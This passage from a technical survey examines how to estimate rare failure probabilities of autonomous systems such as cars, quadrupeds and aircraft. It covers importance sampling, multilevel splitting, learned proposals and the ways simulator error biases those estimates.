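| Aircraft avoidance | 40 | $2.23 \times 10^{-5}$ | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 200 | $6.59 \times 10^{-5}$ | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

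The policy-gradient method from the 2022 pendulum study did worse than plain sampling on the last three systems. A proposal that responds to the state is therefore not enough, and the training procedure matters just as much. The small errors in the last column are near the limit of what the comparison can detect, because the "true" probabilities are themselves estimates from ten million plain rollouts. For the pendulum, those rollouts produced about 196 failures, which gives an uncertainty of 7%.

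These tests also had only one to six disturbance values per step. Corso and colleagues report that both of their methods failed in early trials with many values per step. A video model driven by hundreds of thousands of noise values has far more disturbance values than any test in the table.

### Learning the failure probability of each state

*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates $v(s)$ directly. Its method, accelerated policy evaluation, updates $v(s)$ after every step, without waiting for the rollout to end. Each update uses the weighted estimate for the next state, and the method then moves the proposal towards the ideal formula above. In a small grid world with a failure probability of about 0.4%, the estimates settled after about 550 episodes, compared with 19,300 for plain sampling.

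Xu and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values when they use a table of states. For larger problems, which need approximations, they represent $v$ with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between observed states. They represent the proposal with a normalising flow, a network that transforms simple random noise into a more complicated distribution whose density can still be computed.

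Their hardest test is a car turning left across the path of another, with a true crash probability of $1.70 \times 10^{-6}$. After about 1,000 episodes, the learned proposal caused a crash in 75% of runs. They write that the estimate converges to the true value, but over five repetitions the estimates were too high by $1.08 \times 10^{-6}$ on average, with a standard deviation of $2.88 \times 10^{-6}$. The method found the right order of magnitude, which plain sampling could not do with so few runs, but any single estimate could be off by more than the true probability. Always answering zero would have given a smaller root-mean-square error ($1.7 \times 10^{-6}$ against $3.1 \times 10^{-6}$), so root-mean-square error is a poor way to compare methods for rare events.

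The reported estimate is the learned value of $v$ at the starting state, which is not guaranteed to be unbiased when approximations are used. A tester could avoid this problem by using the learned proposal to generate a fresh set of weighted rollouts.

### Reaching rare failures in stages

A tester can also use multilevel splitting, which estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. In the running example, the gap is 8 metres or less with probability 0.0297. Among runs that meet that threshold, the gap is 3 metres or less with probability 0.0100, and among those, it is zero with probability 0.0034. The product is $10^{-6}$, but a tester can estimate each factor from a few thousand runs, provided there is a way to generate runs that already meet the previous threshold.

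Sinha, O’Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), replace the hard thresholds with soft ones. If $c(\mathbf{x})$ is the score and a failure is a score of at most $\gamma$, stage $k$ samples from a distribution proportional to

$$p(\mathbf{x})\,\exp\left(-\beta_k \max(0,\; c(\mathbf{x}) - \gamma)\right).$$

At $\beta_0 = 0$ this is the nominal distribution. As $\beta_k$ grows, safe rollouts become less probable until mostly failures remain. Let $Z_k$ be the average of the exponential factor under $p$. It falls from 1 towards $\mu$, so the method estimates each ratio $Z_k/Z_{k-1}$ from samples at stages $k-1$ and $k$ and multiplies the ratios together. A final correction accounts for the safe rollouts left at the last stage.

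Each stage resamples the previous stage's rollouts in favour of the more dangerous ones, then moves them with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradients of the score and of $\log p$ to take long steps towards probable, dangerous disturbances. A normalising flow reshapes the samples at each stage into roughly the same bell-shaped distribution, which increases the overlap between neighbouring stages and makes the ratios more precise. The computation needed for a given precision grows with $(\log \mu)^2$, compared with $1/\mu$ for plain sampling. Going from $\mu = 10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$ therefore takes about four times as much computation instead of a thousand times as much.

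In one test, a rocket landing in gusts described by 100 numbers failed with probability $2.3 \times 10^{-5}$. With 50,000 to 100,000 simulator runs per estimate, the typical error was about 10%, compared with about 105% for plain sampling. A harder case was a controller that drives an underpowered car up a hill. Other researchers had formally proved that it meets its target from every start with zero velocity, but it failed with probability $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ when Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting velocity. The failures formed a thin, irregular region, and the error was about 31%, compared with 49% for plain sampling and 74% for splitting with hard thresholds.

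They also compared two policies for a racing game with average scores of 903 and 899. Although these averages are close, one policy was more than twice as likely to get a very low score (the probabilities were about $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ and $9.5 \times 10^{-6}$). The game provides no gradients, so they used gradients from a Gaussian process fitted to its scores.

### Starting from a stress test

A tester who has already run AST knows which disturbances lead to likely failures. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) use this knowledge to build a proposal distribution. They train a searcher to choose the most likely path to failure from any state. During estimation, they draw a disturbance from $p$ at each step and leave it unchanged with probability $\epsilon$. Otherwise, they add the searcher's chosen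 disturbance to the draw, so the disturbances vary around the searcher's choice.

Lipkis and Agogino tested the method on an aircraft that drifts sideways in gusts for ten steps and fails if it lands too far from the centreline. The aircraft doesn't steer, so a formula gives the exact failure probability, $4.02 \times 10^{-13}$. Plain sampling would need about 2.5 trillion landings to see one failure. They trained the searcher for 25,000 episodes, ran ten million more with $\epsilon = 0.05$, and got $3.25 \times 10^{-13}$ with a standard error of $1.38 \times 10^{-13}$. That is a good estimate of such a small probability, but the problem is very simple. They report that a partly trained searcher consistently underestimates the probability, and that estimates get worse over longer rollouts.

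The searcher also learns only the most likely failure from each state. With several known failures, the tester can build a proposal around each one, but must use the same one for the whole rollout. If one failure needs steady gusts from the left and another needs steady gusts from the right, choosing again at every step would mostly produce gusts that cancel out.

The methods differ mainly in what the tester must be able to get from the simulator:

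| Method | What the tester needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, ignoring the state | A score and the density of $p$ | Cannot adapt the disturbances during a rollout |
| State-dependent proposal | Also the current state at each step | Tested with few disturbance values per step |
| Accelerated policy evaluation | Also the current state at each step | The learned value may be biased |
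| Bridge sampling | A score, the density of $p$, and gradients or a substitute for them | Can miss failures that its samples never reach |
| Proposal from AST | A trained searcher and the density of $p$ | Inherits whatever the searcher missed |

All of these methods also need thousands of rollouts, so they are much more practical in simulators that predict a few physical quantities than in slow video models.

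### When a few rollouts dominate

The importance weight of a long rollout is a product of many ratios, so it can vary enormously from one rollout to another. Suppose each step has standard normal noise, and the proposal shifts its mean by 0.3. The average weight under $q$ is always 1, but the average squared weight after $T$ steps is $e^{0.09T}$, which is about 6 after 20 steps and 66 million after 200. At 200 steps, a tiny share of the rollouts accounts for nearly all of the total weight.

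In their braking test, Innes and Ramamoorthy tried both a trained proposal and a fixed one on 100-step rollouts. The fixed proposal caused 77 crashes in 100 runs and gave an estimate of $2.6 \times 10^{-48}$, with a standard error of only 18%. With 1,000 runs, its estimate was $4.8 \times 10^{-44}$, about 18,000 times higher. The trained proposal caused fewer crashes, 52 in 100 runs, and gave an estimate of $5 \times 10^{-15}$. The fixed proposal probably made the detector miss the front car far more often than a crash requires, and each unnecessary miss shrinks the run's weight. So neither a high crash rate nor a small standard error is a reliable sign of a good proposal.

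A common diagnostic is the effective sample size,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

It equals the number of rollouts if all the weights are equal, and 1 if a single weight dominates. For a failure probability, the tester should calculate it over the failures only, because safe rollouts contribute nothing to the estimate. The estimated relative error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_{\text{eff}}} - \frac{1}{N}},$$

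or roughly $1/\sqrt{N_{\text{eff}}}$. This is the rule for plain sampling with the effective number of failures in place of the actual number. The 125 equally weighted crashes in the running example have an effective sample size of 125, which gives the 8% error calculated above. For the drifting aircraft, the reported standard error implies an effective sample size of about six. Ten million rollouts were worth six equally weighted failures.

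Innes and Ramamoorthy smooth the weights, making them less unequal, by replacing $w$ with $w^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Training their proposal could otherwise stall on a few rollouts with large weights. They smooth only during training and use the original weights in the final estimate, which therefore stays unbiased. In the running example, smoothing the final weights with $\alpha = 0.5$ would raise the weight of a crash from $8 \times 10^{-6}$ to about $2.8 \times 10^{-3}$, making the estimate about 350 times too high. Capping large weights would make the final estimate too low.

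### Failures the proposal hardly ever samples

The effective sample size describes only the failures in the sample. Suppose the simulator in the running example has the spurious crash, so its failure probability is $10^{-4}$. The tester knows only about the crash with all three events and raises each event's probability to 0.9999. In about nine experiments out of ten, 1,000 runs contain no spurious crash. The estimate is then $10^{-6}$, which is a hundred times too low, even though the apparent error is below 0.1% and the effective sample size is nearly 1,000. In most of the remaining experiments, one spurious crash appears with a weight of about 0.99 and raises the estimate to $10^{-3}$, which is ten times too high. The estimator is unbiased, so its average over all experiments is exactly right, but a tester who runs only one experiment will probably get an estimate that is far too low.

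When Corso and colleagues used a single state-dependent proposal with continuous pushes on the pendulum, it tended to find only one of the two directions of falling. The estimates were 51% too low on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points over ten trials, so repeating the experiment would not have revealed the problem. In the left-turn test by Xu and colleagues, the cross-entropy method caused crashes more often than their own method did, but its estimates were close to zero every time. Xu and colleagues suspect that the cross-entropy method concentrated on a subset of the ways to crash.

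Several proposals can cover several kinds of failure. Corso, Kim and their co-authors train a set of $M$ proposals together, assigning each rollout to the proposal most likely to have produced it and refitting each proposal to its own rollouts. The weight then uses the average of all the proposals:

$$w(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} q_m(\mathbf{x})}.$$

A rollout that is improbable under one proposal but common under another no longer gets a huge weight. On the pendulum with continuous pushes, adding a second proposal reduced the average bias from −51% to −4%, as each proposal specialised in one direction. Adding proposals helps only with kinds of failure that at least one of them finds during training.

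Defensive importance sampling limits extreme weights by mixing the nominal distribution $p$ into the proposal $q$. If a share $\epsilon$ of the rollouts come from $p$, the mixture's density is at least $\epsilon p$ and no weight can exceed $1/\epsilon$. This bound holds only if the tester chooses between $p$ and $q$ once per rollout. Lipkis and Agogino choose at every step, which limits each step's ratio to 20 but the product over ten steps only to $20^{10}$, or about $10^{13}$. The pendulum study found no benefit from including the nominal distribution. One sentence in its appendix contradicts this finding, but the explanation that follows, that the nominal distribution never produced a failure, supports the main text.

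Defensive sampling doesn't make hidden failures much easier to find, either. With 10,000 rollouts and $\epsilon = 0.1$, about 1,000 come from $p$. If an unknown kind of failure appears in none of those, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on its probability.

Several checks can expose a poor proposal before the tester relies on the number:

- Calculate $p/q$ for every failure that earlier searches found. If one such failure would change the estimate substantially when divided by $N$, the proposal produces it too rarely. In the example above, the spurious crash would add $10^{-3}$ to an estimate of $10^{-6}$.
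- Repeat the estimate with proposals trained from different starting points, and with many more rollouts. An estimate that keeps rising, as it did with the fixed braking proposal, has not settled.
- Relax the definition of failure until plain sampling can measure its probability, and see whether the two methods agree there.

None of these checks gives a guarantee. For an upper bound that doesn't depend on the proposal, Lipkis and Agogino suggest running a separate set of plain rollouts, which gives a bound even if none of them fails. One formula they offer, a Chernoff bound, is much looser than necessary. With ten million rollouts and no failures, it puts $\mu$ below about $8 \times 10^{-4}$ at 95% confidence, whereas the rule of three gives a bound of $3 \times 10^{-7}$. Even the tighter bound is almost a million times the true value in their aircraft test.

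Certifying a tighter bound requires knowledge beyond sampled outcomes. Suppose the tester can prove that removing an event from the running example never causes a crash. In a deterministic simulator, three safe runs, one for each pair of events, would then show that a crash requires all three events, so $\mu$ is at most $10^{-6}$. More generally, the tester can use importance sampling to estimate the total probability of all rollouts not proved safe, which is at least $\mu$. The proof is difficult because a neural network trained on recordings may not follow even a sensible rule like this one.

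### A quadruped on uneven ground

The July 2026 study *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* uses importance sampling to measure the failure rate of the Go2 robot. The criticality world model is a small network that takes the robot's state, a height map of the ground and a possible bump or hollow ahead, and outputs a risk score. Despite its name, it does not generate trajectories. The rollouts run in MuJoCo, a hand-built physics simulator.

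The disturbance at each step is one of 10,000 terrain shapes, which combine ten values each for distance, sideways position, radius and height. All are equally likely under the nominal distribution. When the highest risk score exceeds 0.3, the proposal samples shapes in proportion to their scores, with 1% uniform sampling mixed in. It switches back to uniform sampling if a rollout's accumulated weight becomes too small. The switch does not bias the estimate, because it depends only on earlier steps and the recorded weights use the distribution actually applied. A failure is a fall, a hard collision of the body or thigh, getting stuck, or not reaching the end of the terrain in time.

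The study multiplies the ratios over the steps and averages the weighted failures, as in the estimator above. It estimates a failure probability of $3.58 \times 10^{-4}$ for the original policy from 119,990 rollouts. Plain sampling would have produced about 43 failures in that many rollouts, for a relative error of about 15%. The weighted test produced at least 681 failures, since the improved policy avoided 681 of them on matched rollouts. The estimate for the improved policy is $1.47 \times 10^{-4}$, which is 59% lower.

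It is unclear how much the extra failures improved the estimate's precision. The study plots 95% intervals for the Go2, computed by resampling the rollouts, but does not print the numbers. It reports an effective sample size only for a separate test in which a real robot arm had to put a banana on a plate in 50 trials drawn from a risk-based proposal. The estimated failure rate in that test was 11.2% for the original policy (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) and 3.7% for the improved one (1.3% to 6.6%). The weights of the 50 trials, including the successes, had an effective sample size of 12.4. Resampling the same trials also can't account for a heavily weighted failure that was not among them.

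The risk scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, since the weights depend only on how often the proposal selects each terrain shape. But the same model is used to select the training data, determine when the specialised policy takes over from the original one, and build the proposal for the test. If it gives a low score to some dangerous terrain while rating other shapes as risky, that terrain will rarely appear in either training or the test. The 1% of uniform sampling keeps the estimator unbiased, but the few failures found there can have very large weights. A proposal built from a separately trained model would be a useful check. The uniform distribution over terrain shapes was chosen for the experiment, so the estimate of 3.6 failures in 10,000 rollouts applies to that grid of bumps and hollows rather than to the ground a Go2 would meet in use.

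## How simulator error enters the estimate

Importance sampling estimates the failure probability in the simulator, but the tester wants the one in the reference system. Call these $\mu_{\text{sim}}$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, and let $\hat\mu$ be the estimate. Its total error has two parts:

$$\hat\mu - \mu_{\text{ref}} = (\hat\mu - \mu_{\text{sim}}) + (\mu_{\text{sim}} - \mu_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first bracket is sampling error and the second is simulator error. Since the estimator is unbiased for $\mu_{\text{sim}}$, its mean squared error around the true value is $\text{Var}(\hat\mu) + (\mu_{\text{sim}} - \mu_{\text{ref}})^2$. More rollouts or a better proposal reduce the variance but don't change the squared simulator error.

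So far in the running example, the tester has known the true probability of each of the three events. Suppose the tester instead takes these probabilities from the learned simulator, which generates each event with probability 0.005, half the true value. The tester again raises each probability to 0.5. About 125 of 1,000 runs crash, as before, but each crash now has weight $(0.005/0.5)^3 = 10^{-6}$. The estimate is $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$, one eighth of the true crash probability.

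The reported standard error is still 8%, because it depends only on the number of crashes and how equal their weights are. The true value is about 84 standard errors above the estimate. A million runs would reduce the standard error to about 0.3% but would not correct the estimate.

Errors in the simulator's physics carry over into the estimate. The simulator's transition probabilities cancel out of the importance weights, so the weights don't correct these errors.

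### A bound from the error per step

One way to limit simulator error is to limit the error in each predicted step. Suppose that, for every state and action, the total variation distance between the simulator's next-state distribution and the true one is at most $\epsilon$, meaning that the probabilities they assign to any set of next states differ by at most $\epsilon$.

Now imagine running the simulator and the reference system side by side, with their random draws linked so that they agree as often as possible. They stay together at each step with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, and therefore over all $T$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^T$. One can fail without the other only if they have separated, so

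$$|\mu_{\text{sim}} - \mu_{\text{ref}}| \le 1 - (1-\epsilon)^T \le T\epsilon.$$

This is a version of the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the middle expression by tracking how much the two distributions still overlap after each step. The more common proof adds the same error at every step, so its bound eventually exceeds 1.

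With 100 steps and $\epsilon = 10^{-3}$, the bound is about 0.1. A simulator with this error could give a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ for a policy that actually fails in 9% of rollouts. Using the bound to guarantee an estimate of $10^{-6}$ to within 10% would require $\epsilon = 10^{-9}$. Ruling out a missing transition with probability $10^{-9}$ would take about three billion observations from a single state and action, by the rule of three.

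Lobel and Parr show that their bound is tight, so a better proof could not improve it. Their example adapts easily to failures. In the adapted version, the real system never fails, but the simulator jumps to a failed state with probability $\epsilon$ at every step. The simulator meets the condition on each step, and its failure probability equals the full bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* concludes that any improvement has to come from how developers train the simulator.

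The condition is also hard to check. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that total variation is difficult to estimate or minimise directly. It suggests that learned models have a bad reputation for compounding errors mainly because they are trained to minimise a different one-step error from the one the theory uses. For example, two deterministic predictions that differ by a millimetre have a total variation distance of 1, the largest possible, so the bound places no limit on the failure probability.

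### The average over true failures

A more useful formula compares the probabilities of whole rollouts. Let $\tau$ be a complete rollout, including the disturbances, states and actions, and let

$$L(\tau) = \frac{P_{\text{sim}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}$$

be its probability in the simulator divided by its probability in the reference system. The simulator's failure probability is the sum of $P_{\text{sim}}(\tau)$ over all failing rollouts. Some of these are possible in the reference system, and for them $P_{\text{sim}}(\tau) = P_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,L(\tau)$. Let $S$ be the total simulated probability of the others, which are impossible in reality. Dividing the sum by $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ gives

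$$\frac{\mu_{\text{sim}}}{\mu_{\text{ref}}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[L(\tau) \mid \tau \in F\right] + \frac{S}{\mu_{\text{ref}}}.$$

The first term is the average likelihood ratio over true failures, weighted by how often each happens in reality. It is below 1 when the simulator misses failures or makes them too rare. The second term adds the spurious failures. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, use the same identity for general events, in a setting where the second term is zero.

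In the example with halved probabilities, every true crash has $L = 1/8$ and there are no spurious crashes, so the ratio is 1/8. With correct probabilities and the spurious crash that needs only hard braking and a slippery patch, the ratio is $1 + 99 = 100$. The two terms can also offset each other. A simulator that can't produce the true crash but produces a spurious one with probability $10^{-6}$ gives the correct estimate. If engineers changed the policy to prevent the spurious crash, the estimate would fall to zero, but the car would be as dangerous as before.

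The policy's action probabilities cancel from $L$ because the same policy runs in both systems, leaving a product of ratios, one for each step. If the simulator makes every step of a failing 100-step rollout 1% too improbable, then $L = 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. At 5% per step, $L$ is about 0.006. If the probability of each step leading to a failure instead has a relative error of at most 0.1%, the first term is within about 10% of 1, however rare the failure is. The tester therefore needs a simulator that has low relative error on the rollouts that lead to failure and produces few spurious failures.

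Accuracy on ordinary data doesn't constrain $L$ on the failures. Over all rollouts of the reference system, $L$ averages at most 1. With $\mu_{\text{ref}} = 10^{-6}$, it could average 1,000 on the failures and 0.999 on everything else, and no test on ordinary rollouts would detect this. It could also be zero on the failures. A test set of 10,000 recorded episodes has only a 1% chance of containing a failure, so the test score usually doesn't depend on the value of $L$ there. *Where World Models Break* makes a similar objection to standard evaluations, which average prediction errors over benign cases.

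If the tester knows which parameter might be wrong, the simulated failures can show how much it matters. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, start from the fact that

$$\frac{\partial \log \mu}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \log P_\theta(\tau)}{\partial \theta} \,\middle|\, \tau \in F\right].$$

The left side is the relative change in the failure probability per unit change in the parameter $\theta$. The right side is an average over failures, which the tester can compute from the weighted failures of an importance-sampling run. If all three events in the running example share one probability, raising it by 1% raises the failure probability by about 3%.

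A small error in a parameter that controls a tail can cause a large error in the estimated failure probability. Suppose a failure happens when one normally distributed disturbance exceeds its mean by 4.75 standard deviations, which has a probability of $10^{-6}$. If the true mean is a tenth of a standard deviation higher than in the simulator, the true failure probability is 63% higher. If the simulator's standard deviation is 10% too small, its failure probability is about 16 times too low. A standard deviation estimated from 100 recorded values still has an error of about 7%.

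### Failures built from common events

The identity allows a simulator to get a failure's probability right without training on an example of that failure. A network uses the same weights in ordinary and rare situations, so what it learns about common events may carry over to rare combinations of those events. This is the best argument for estimating the probability of rare failures in a learned simulator.

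In the running example, 10,000 recorded episodes contain each event about 100 times, which is enough to estimate each probability to within about 10%. If the events are independent, the product of their probabilities has a relative error of $\sqrt{3} \times 10\% \approx 17\%$. Measuring the crash probability directly with the same precision would take about 34 crashes, or about 34 million episodes, which is 3,400 times as many as were recorded.

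The saving depends on how far the failure breaks down into commoner parts. The table gives the number of recorded episodes needed to determine a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ to within 17%, if the failure requires several independent events with equal probabilities:

| Events required | Probability of each | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 34 million |
| 2 | 0.001 | 67,000 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
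| 6 | 0.1 | 1,800 |

These numbers assume that the simulator combines the events correctly, which is much harder to learn from the recording. Each pair of events occurs together in about one of the 10,000 episodes, and all three almost certainly never do, so the simulator has to extrapolate both how often the events coincide and what happens when they do.

A simulator can misestimate how often events occur together. If one trip in 100,000 runs into a storm that causes all three events at once, the true failure probability is $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, but a simulator that treats the events as independent still gives about $10^{-6}$. The storm raises each event's own probability from 0.01 to only 0.01001, too small a change to detect in 10,000 recorded trips. About nine in ten recordings of that size contain no storm. If a recording contains one storm, a simulator that reproduced the recorded frequency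 would give a probability of $10^{-4}$, about nine times too high.

The simulator can also get the consequences of events wrong, even if all three event probabilities are exact. Suppose it learns that each event alone shortens the smallest gap by 4 metres, from 12 to 8, and adds these effects together. It then predicts a gap of 4 metres with two events, where the true gap is 3, and exactly zero with three. An error of a few centimetres then decides whether the simulator's failure probability is $10^{-6}$ or zero. A hand-built simulator would have the equation for braking distance, but a learned one has to infer from separate events how a late start and a slippery road compound.

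There is some evidence that learned simulators can recombine what they have seen. For example, the model in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* generated realistic failures after fine-tuning only on successes. Estimating the probability of such failures also requires the model to generate them at the right rate.

*WorldGuide* (2026) gives a less optimistic account of training on successes. It describes predictions that return to success after an error, which would push $L$ towards zero on true failures. To correct this, it adds two kinds of failure to the training data. Noisy control, random object placements and scripted mistakes in a simulator produce coarse errors, such as knocked-over objects. Policies saved partway through training produce subtler ones, such as letting go of an object slightly too early. The added failures improve the learned simulator where its data were thin,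 but because they were collected deliberately, they don't show how often failures happen in normal operation.

### Failures that need one large jump

Some failures are not combinations of common events. If a crash requires a load to fall off the truck in front, and this happens on one trip in a million, a recording of 10,000 trips has about a 1% chance of including it. Nothing else in the recording determines how likely the load is to fall, so the simulator's estimate of that probability is pure extrapolation.

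Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, prove a theorem about this contrast. They consider the probability that the sum of $n$ independent random amounts exceeds a high threshold. For example, a robot might slip a little at each step and fail if its total drift is too large. They then cut off the distribution of a single amount at some level $u$, as if the data contained nothing larger, and ask how much of the failure probability remains.

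The answer depends on the tail of the distribution. In a heavy tail of the power-law type, the probability of exceeding $x$ falls roughly like $x^{-\alpha}$. In a light tail it falls at least exponentially. Let the threshold be $bn$, where $b$ is greater than the average amount $m$:

- With a power-law tail ($\alpha > 2$), cutting at or below a level of order $(b-m)n/\sqrt{\log n}$ loses nearly the whole probability as $n$ grows. To lose almost none of it, the cut-off has to grow faster than $n$.
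- With a light tail, a cut-off that grows only like $\log n$ is typically enough.

When slips have heavy tails, their sum usually gets large because of one enormous slip, which the cut-off makes impossible. The sum of light-tailed slips gets large when all of them are somewhat larger than usual, and the data contain slips of that size.

Huang and colleagues turn this into a rough guide to how much data is enough, by setting the cut-off at the largest of $N$ recorded values. For a power-law tail, $N$ should comfortably exceed $n/\mu$. For an exponential distribution, it should exceed

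$$n^{\,1+\sqrt{(2/n)\ln(1/\mu)}}.$$

With $n = 100$ and $\mu = 10^{-7}$, the power law requires a billion recorded values and the exponential about 1,400. The paper describes this part of the analysis as intuitive rather than fully rigorous, but its experiments agree with it. For sums of ten amounts and a target probability near $10^{-5}$, estimates from 1,000 light-tailed values were spread around the true probability, and a million values brought most of them within 20% of it. Power-law estimates were still far too low with 100,000 values, and with a million they were about as good as the light-tailed estimates from 1,000.

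Estimates can also be poor when the tail doesn't follow a power law. Log-normal amounts, whose logarithms follow a normal distribution, gave worse estimates than some power-law amounts, even though a log-normal tail eventually falls faster.

A confidence interval doesn't always reveal the problem. The usual way to compute one is the bootstrap, which redraws the recorded data with replacement many times, repeats the estimate each time and reports the spread. Huang and colleagues tested 95% bootstrap intervals for a probability near $10^{-5}$. With normally distributed amounts, the intervals contained the true value more than 90% of the time, even with only 100 recorded values. These intervals were about 10,000 times as wide as the target probability, which reflected how little data there was. With a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution ($\alpha = 4$), the intervals contained the true value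 far too rarely until there were ten million recorded values. A bootstrap can only redraw values that are in the data, so it can't show the effect of a jump that is missing from them.

They then extended the tail by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model for values beyond a high threshold, to the largest recorded values. This improved coverage in most cases. But when they fitted it to the top 5% of the data by maximum likelihood, the intervals contained the true value in 27% of repetitions with 100,000 values and in none with a million. The fitted shape was slightly wrong, and more data made the interval narrower around a biased estimate. Fitting only the top 0.5% gave 97% coverage with a million values, but a tester with real data doesn't know the true value and so can't use it to choose the cut-off.

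A simpler use of the same theory worked better. In tests with 10,000 to 100,000 values, the moment estimator, which measures tail heaviness, correctly distinguished heavy from light tails but couldn't reliably rank how heavy they were. Testers could apply it to recorded braking strengths or to the errors in a simulator's one-step predictions, and treat a heavy tail as a warning that the estimated failure probability may be much too low.

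Real rollouts differ from these sums because the policy reacts to each disturbance and may correct its effect or make it worse. A neural network also extends the tail rather than cutting it off, in a shape that depends on the network's design. For example, the driver networks that O'Kelly and colleagues trained output a normal distribution for throttle and steering, which has a light tail whatever the data look like. Suppose the true values follow a Student-t distribution with $\alpha = 4$. Values more than five standard deviations above the mean then have a probability of about $10^{-3}$, but a normal distribution with the same standard deviation gives $3 \times 10^{-7}$. This error is easy to catch, since 10,000 recordings would contain about ten such values. It would go unnoticed if the true tail departed from the normal shape only beyond the largest recorded value.

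For each failure from an importance-sampling run, the tester can check which disturbances made it improbable. An estimate is much better supported if it rests on many mildly unusual steps, each common in the training data, than if it rests on a single step beyond anything recorded. This check covers only the failures the simulator can produce.

### Worst cases over nearby distributions

A tester can account for simulator error with distributionally robust estimation. The tester chooses a measure of distance and a radius, then finds the largest failure probability among all distributions within that radius of the simulator's distribution. If the reference system's distribution is among them, this value is an upper bound on the reference system's failure probability.

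For one common measure, the chi-squared divergence, the worst case has a simple formula. Suppose half the average of $(1/L - 1)^2$ over the simulator's rollouts is at most $\rho$. Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that the worst case is then

$$\mu_{\text{sim}} + \sqrt{2\rho\,\mu_{\text{sim}}(1-\mu_{\text{sim}})},$$

until this reaches 1. The next table uses $\rho = 0.01$, which means that the probabilities of whole rollouts are typically off by about 14%. That would be an excellent simulator. The last column uses a Kullback–Leibler divergence of the same size.

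| Simulator's failure probability | Worst case, chi-squared | Worst case, Kullback–Leibler |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.145 |
| $10^{-3}$ | $5.5 \times 10^{-3}$ | $8.2 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-3}$ |

The worst-case failure probability is less than 50% above the simulator's figure for a common failure, but 140 to 1,600 times higher for the rarest. The radius limits an average over all rollouts, and rare failures contribute so little to that average that their probability can grow many times over before the average reaches the limit. With the chi-squared measure, the worst case shrinks only like $\sqrt{\mu_{\text{sim}}}$, so making a policy 100 times safer in the simulator improves the bound about tenfold. With Kullback–Leibler, it shrinks only like $1/\log(1/\mu_{\text{sim}})$. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation*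 (2026) describes the same effect for tails, where the Kullback–Leibler worst case is heavier than any power law.

The bounds get much tighter if the tester knows more about the likelihood ratio than one average. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, derived a bound that amounts to

$$\mu_{\text{ref}} \le \mu_{\text{sim}}^{\,1-1/\alpha}\,\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\left[L^{-\alpha}\right]\right)^{1/\alpha} \quad \text{for every } \alpha > 1.$$

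A large $\alpha$ brings the first factor close to $\mu_{\text{sim}}$ but makes the second depend on the most extreme values of the ratio. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, therefore stress that bounds on rare events require controlling all the moments of the log-likelihood ratio.

In the example above, the mean of the normally distributed disturbance was wrong by a tenth of a standard deviation, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.005, and the true failure probability was 1.63 times the simulator's. A tester who knows only the divergence has to allow for a factor of about 870, but one who knows that the error is a shift of that size in the mean can calculate every moment of $L$ and, with the best choice of $\alpha$, get a factor of 1.68. Robust bounds therefore work well for a known kind of error in a known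 noise model, but for a neural network, nobody knows the moments of $L$ on rollouts that the data do not contain.

The radius also grows with the length of the rollout and the size of the state. Dupuis and colleagues show that their upper bound allows any probability up to 1 once the Kullback–Leibler divergence exceeds $\ln(1/\mu_{\text{sim}})$. For a failure probability of $10^{-6}$, this limit is 13.8. The simulator for ANYmal D predicts 45 numbers at each step. If the errors are independent and normal, and each predicted mean is off by 8% of a standard deviation, the total divergence reaches the limit after 100 steps, or two seconds of walking.

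All these measures are also limited because they compare only the probabilities of rollouts that the simulator can produce. As Aigner-Horev and colleagues note, an event with probability zero under the central distribution has probability zero under every distribution in the set. If the simulator can't produce a crash, the worst-case crash probability is therefore zero, whatever the radius.

The Wasserstein distance avoids this by measuring how far outcomes would have to move, so it can include outcomes the simulator never produces. In the running example, suppose the simulator's smallest gaps may be wrong by an average of 1 centimetre across trips. In the worst case, nearly all trips stay the same and the whole error falls on the few with the smallest gaps, which become crashes. The crash probability is then about $1.4 \times 10^{-3}$, or 1,400 times the simulator's figure, even though most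 engineers would be happy with an average error of 1 centimetre.

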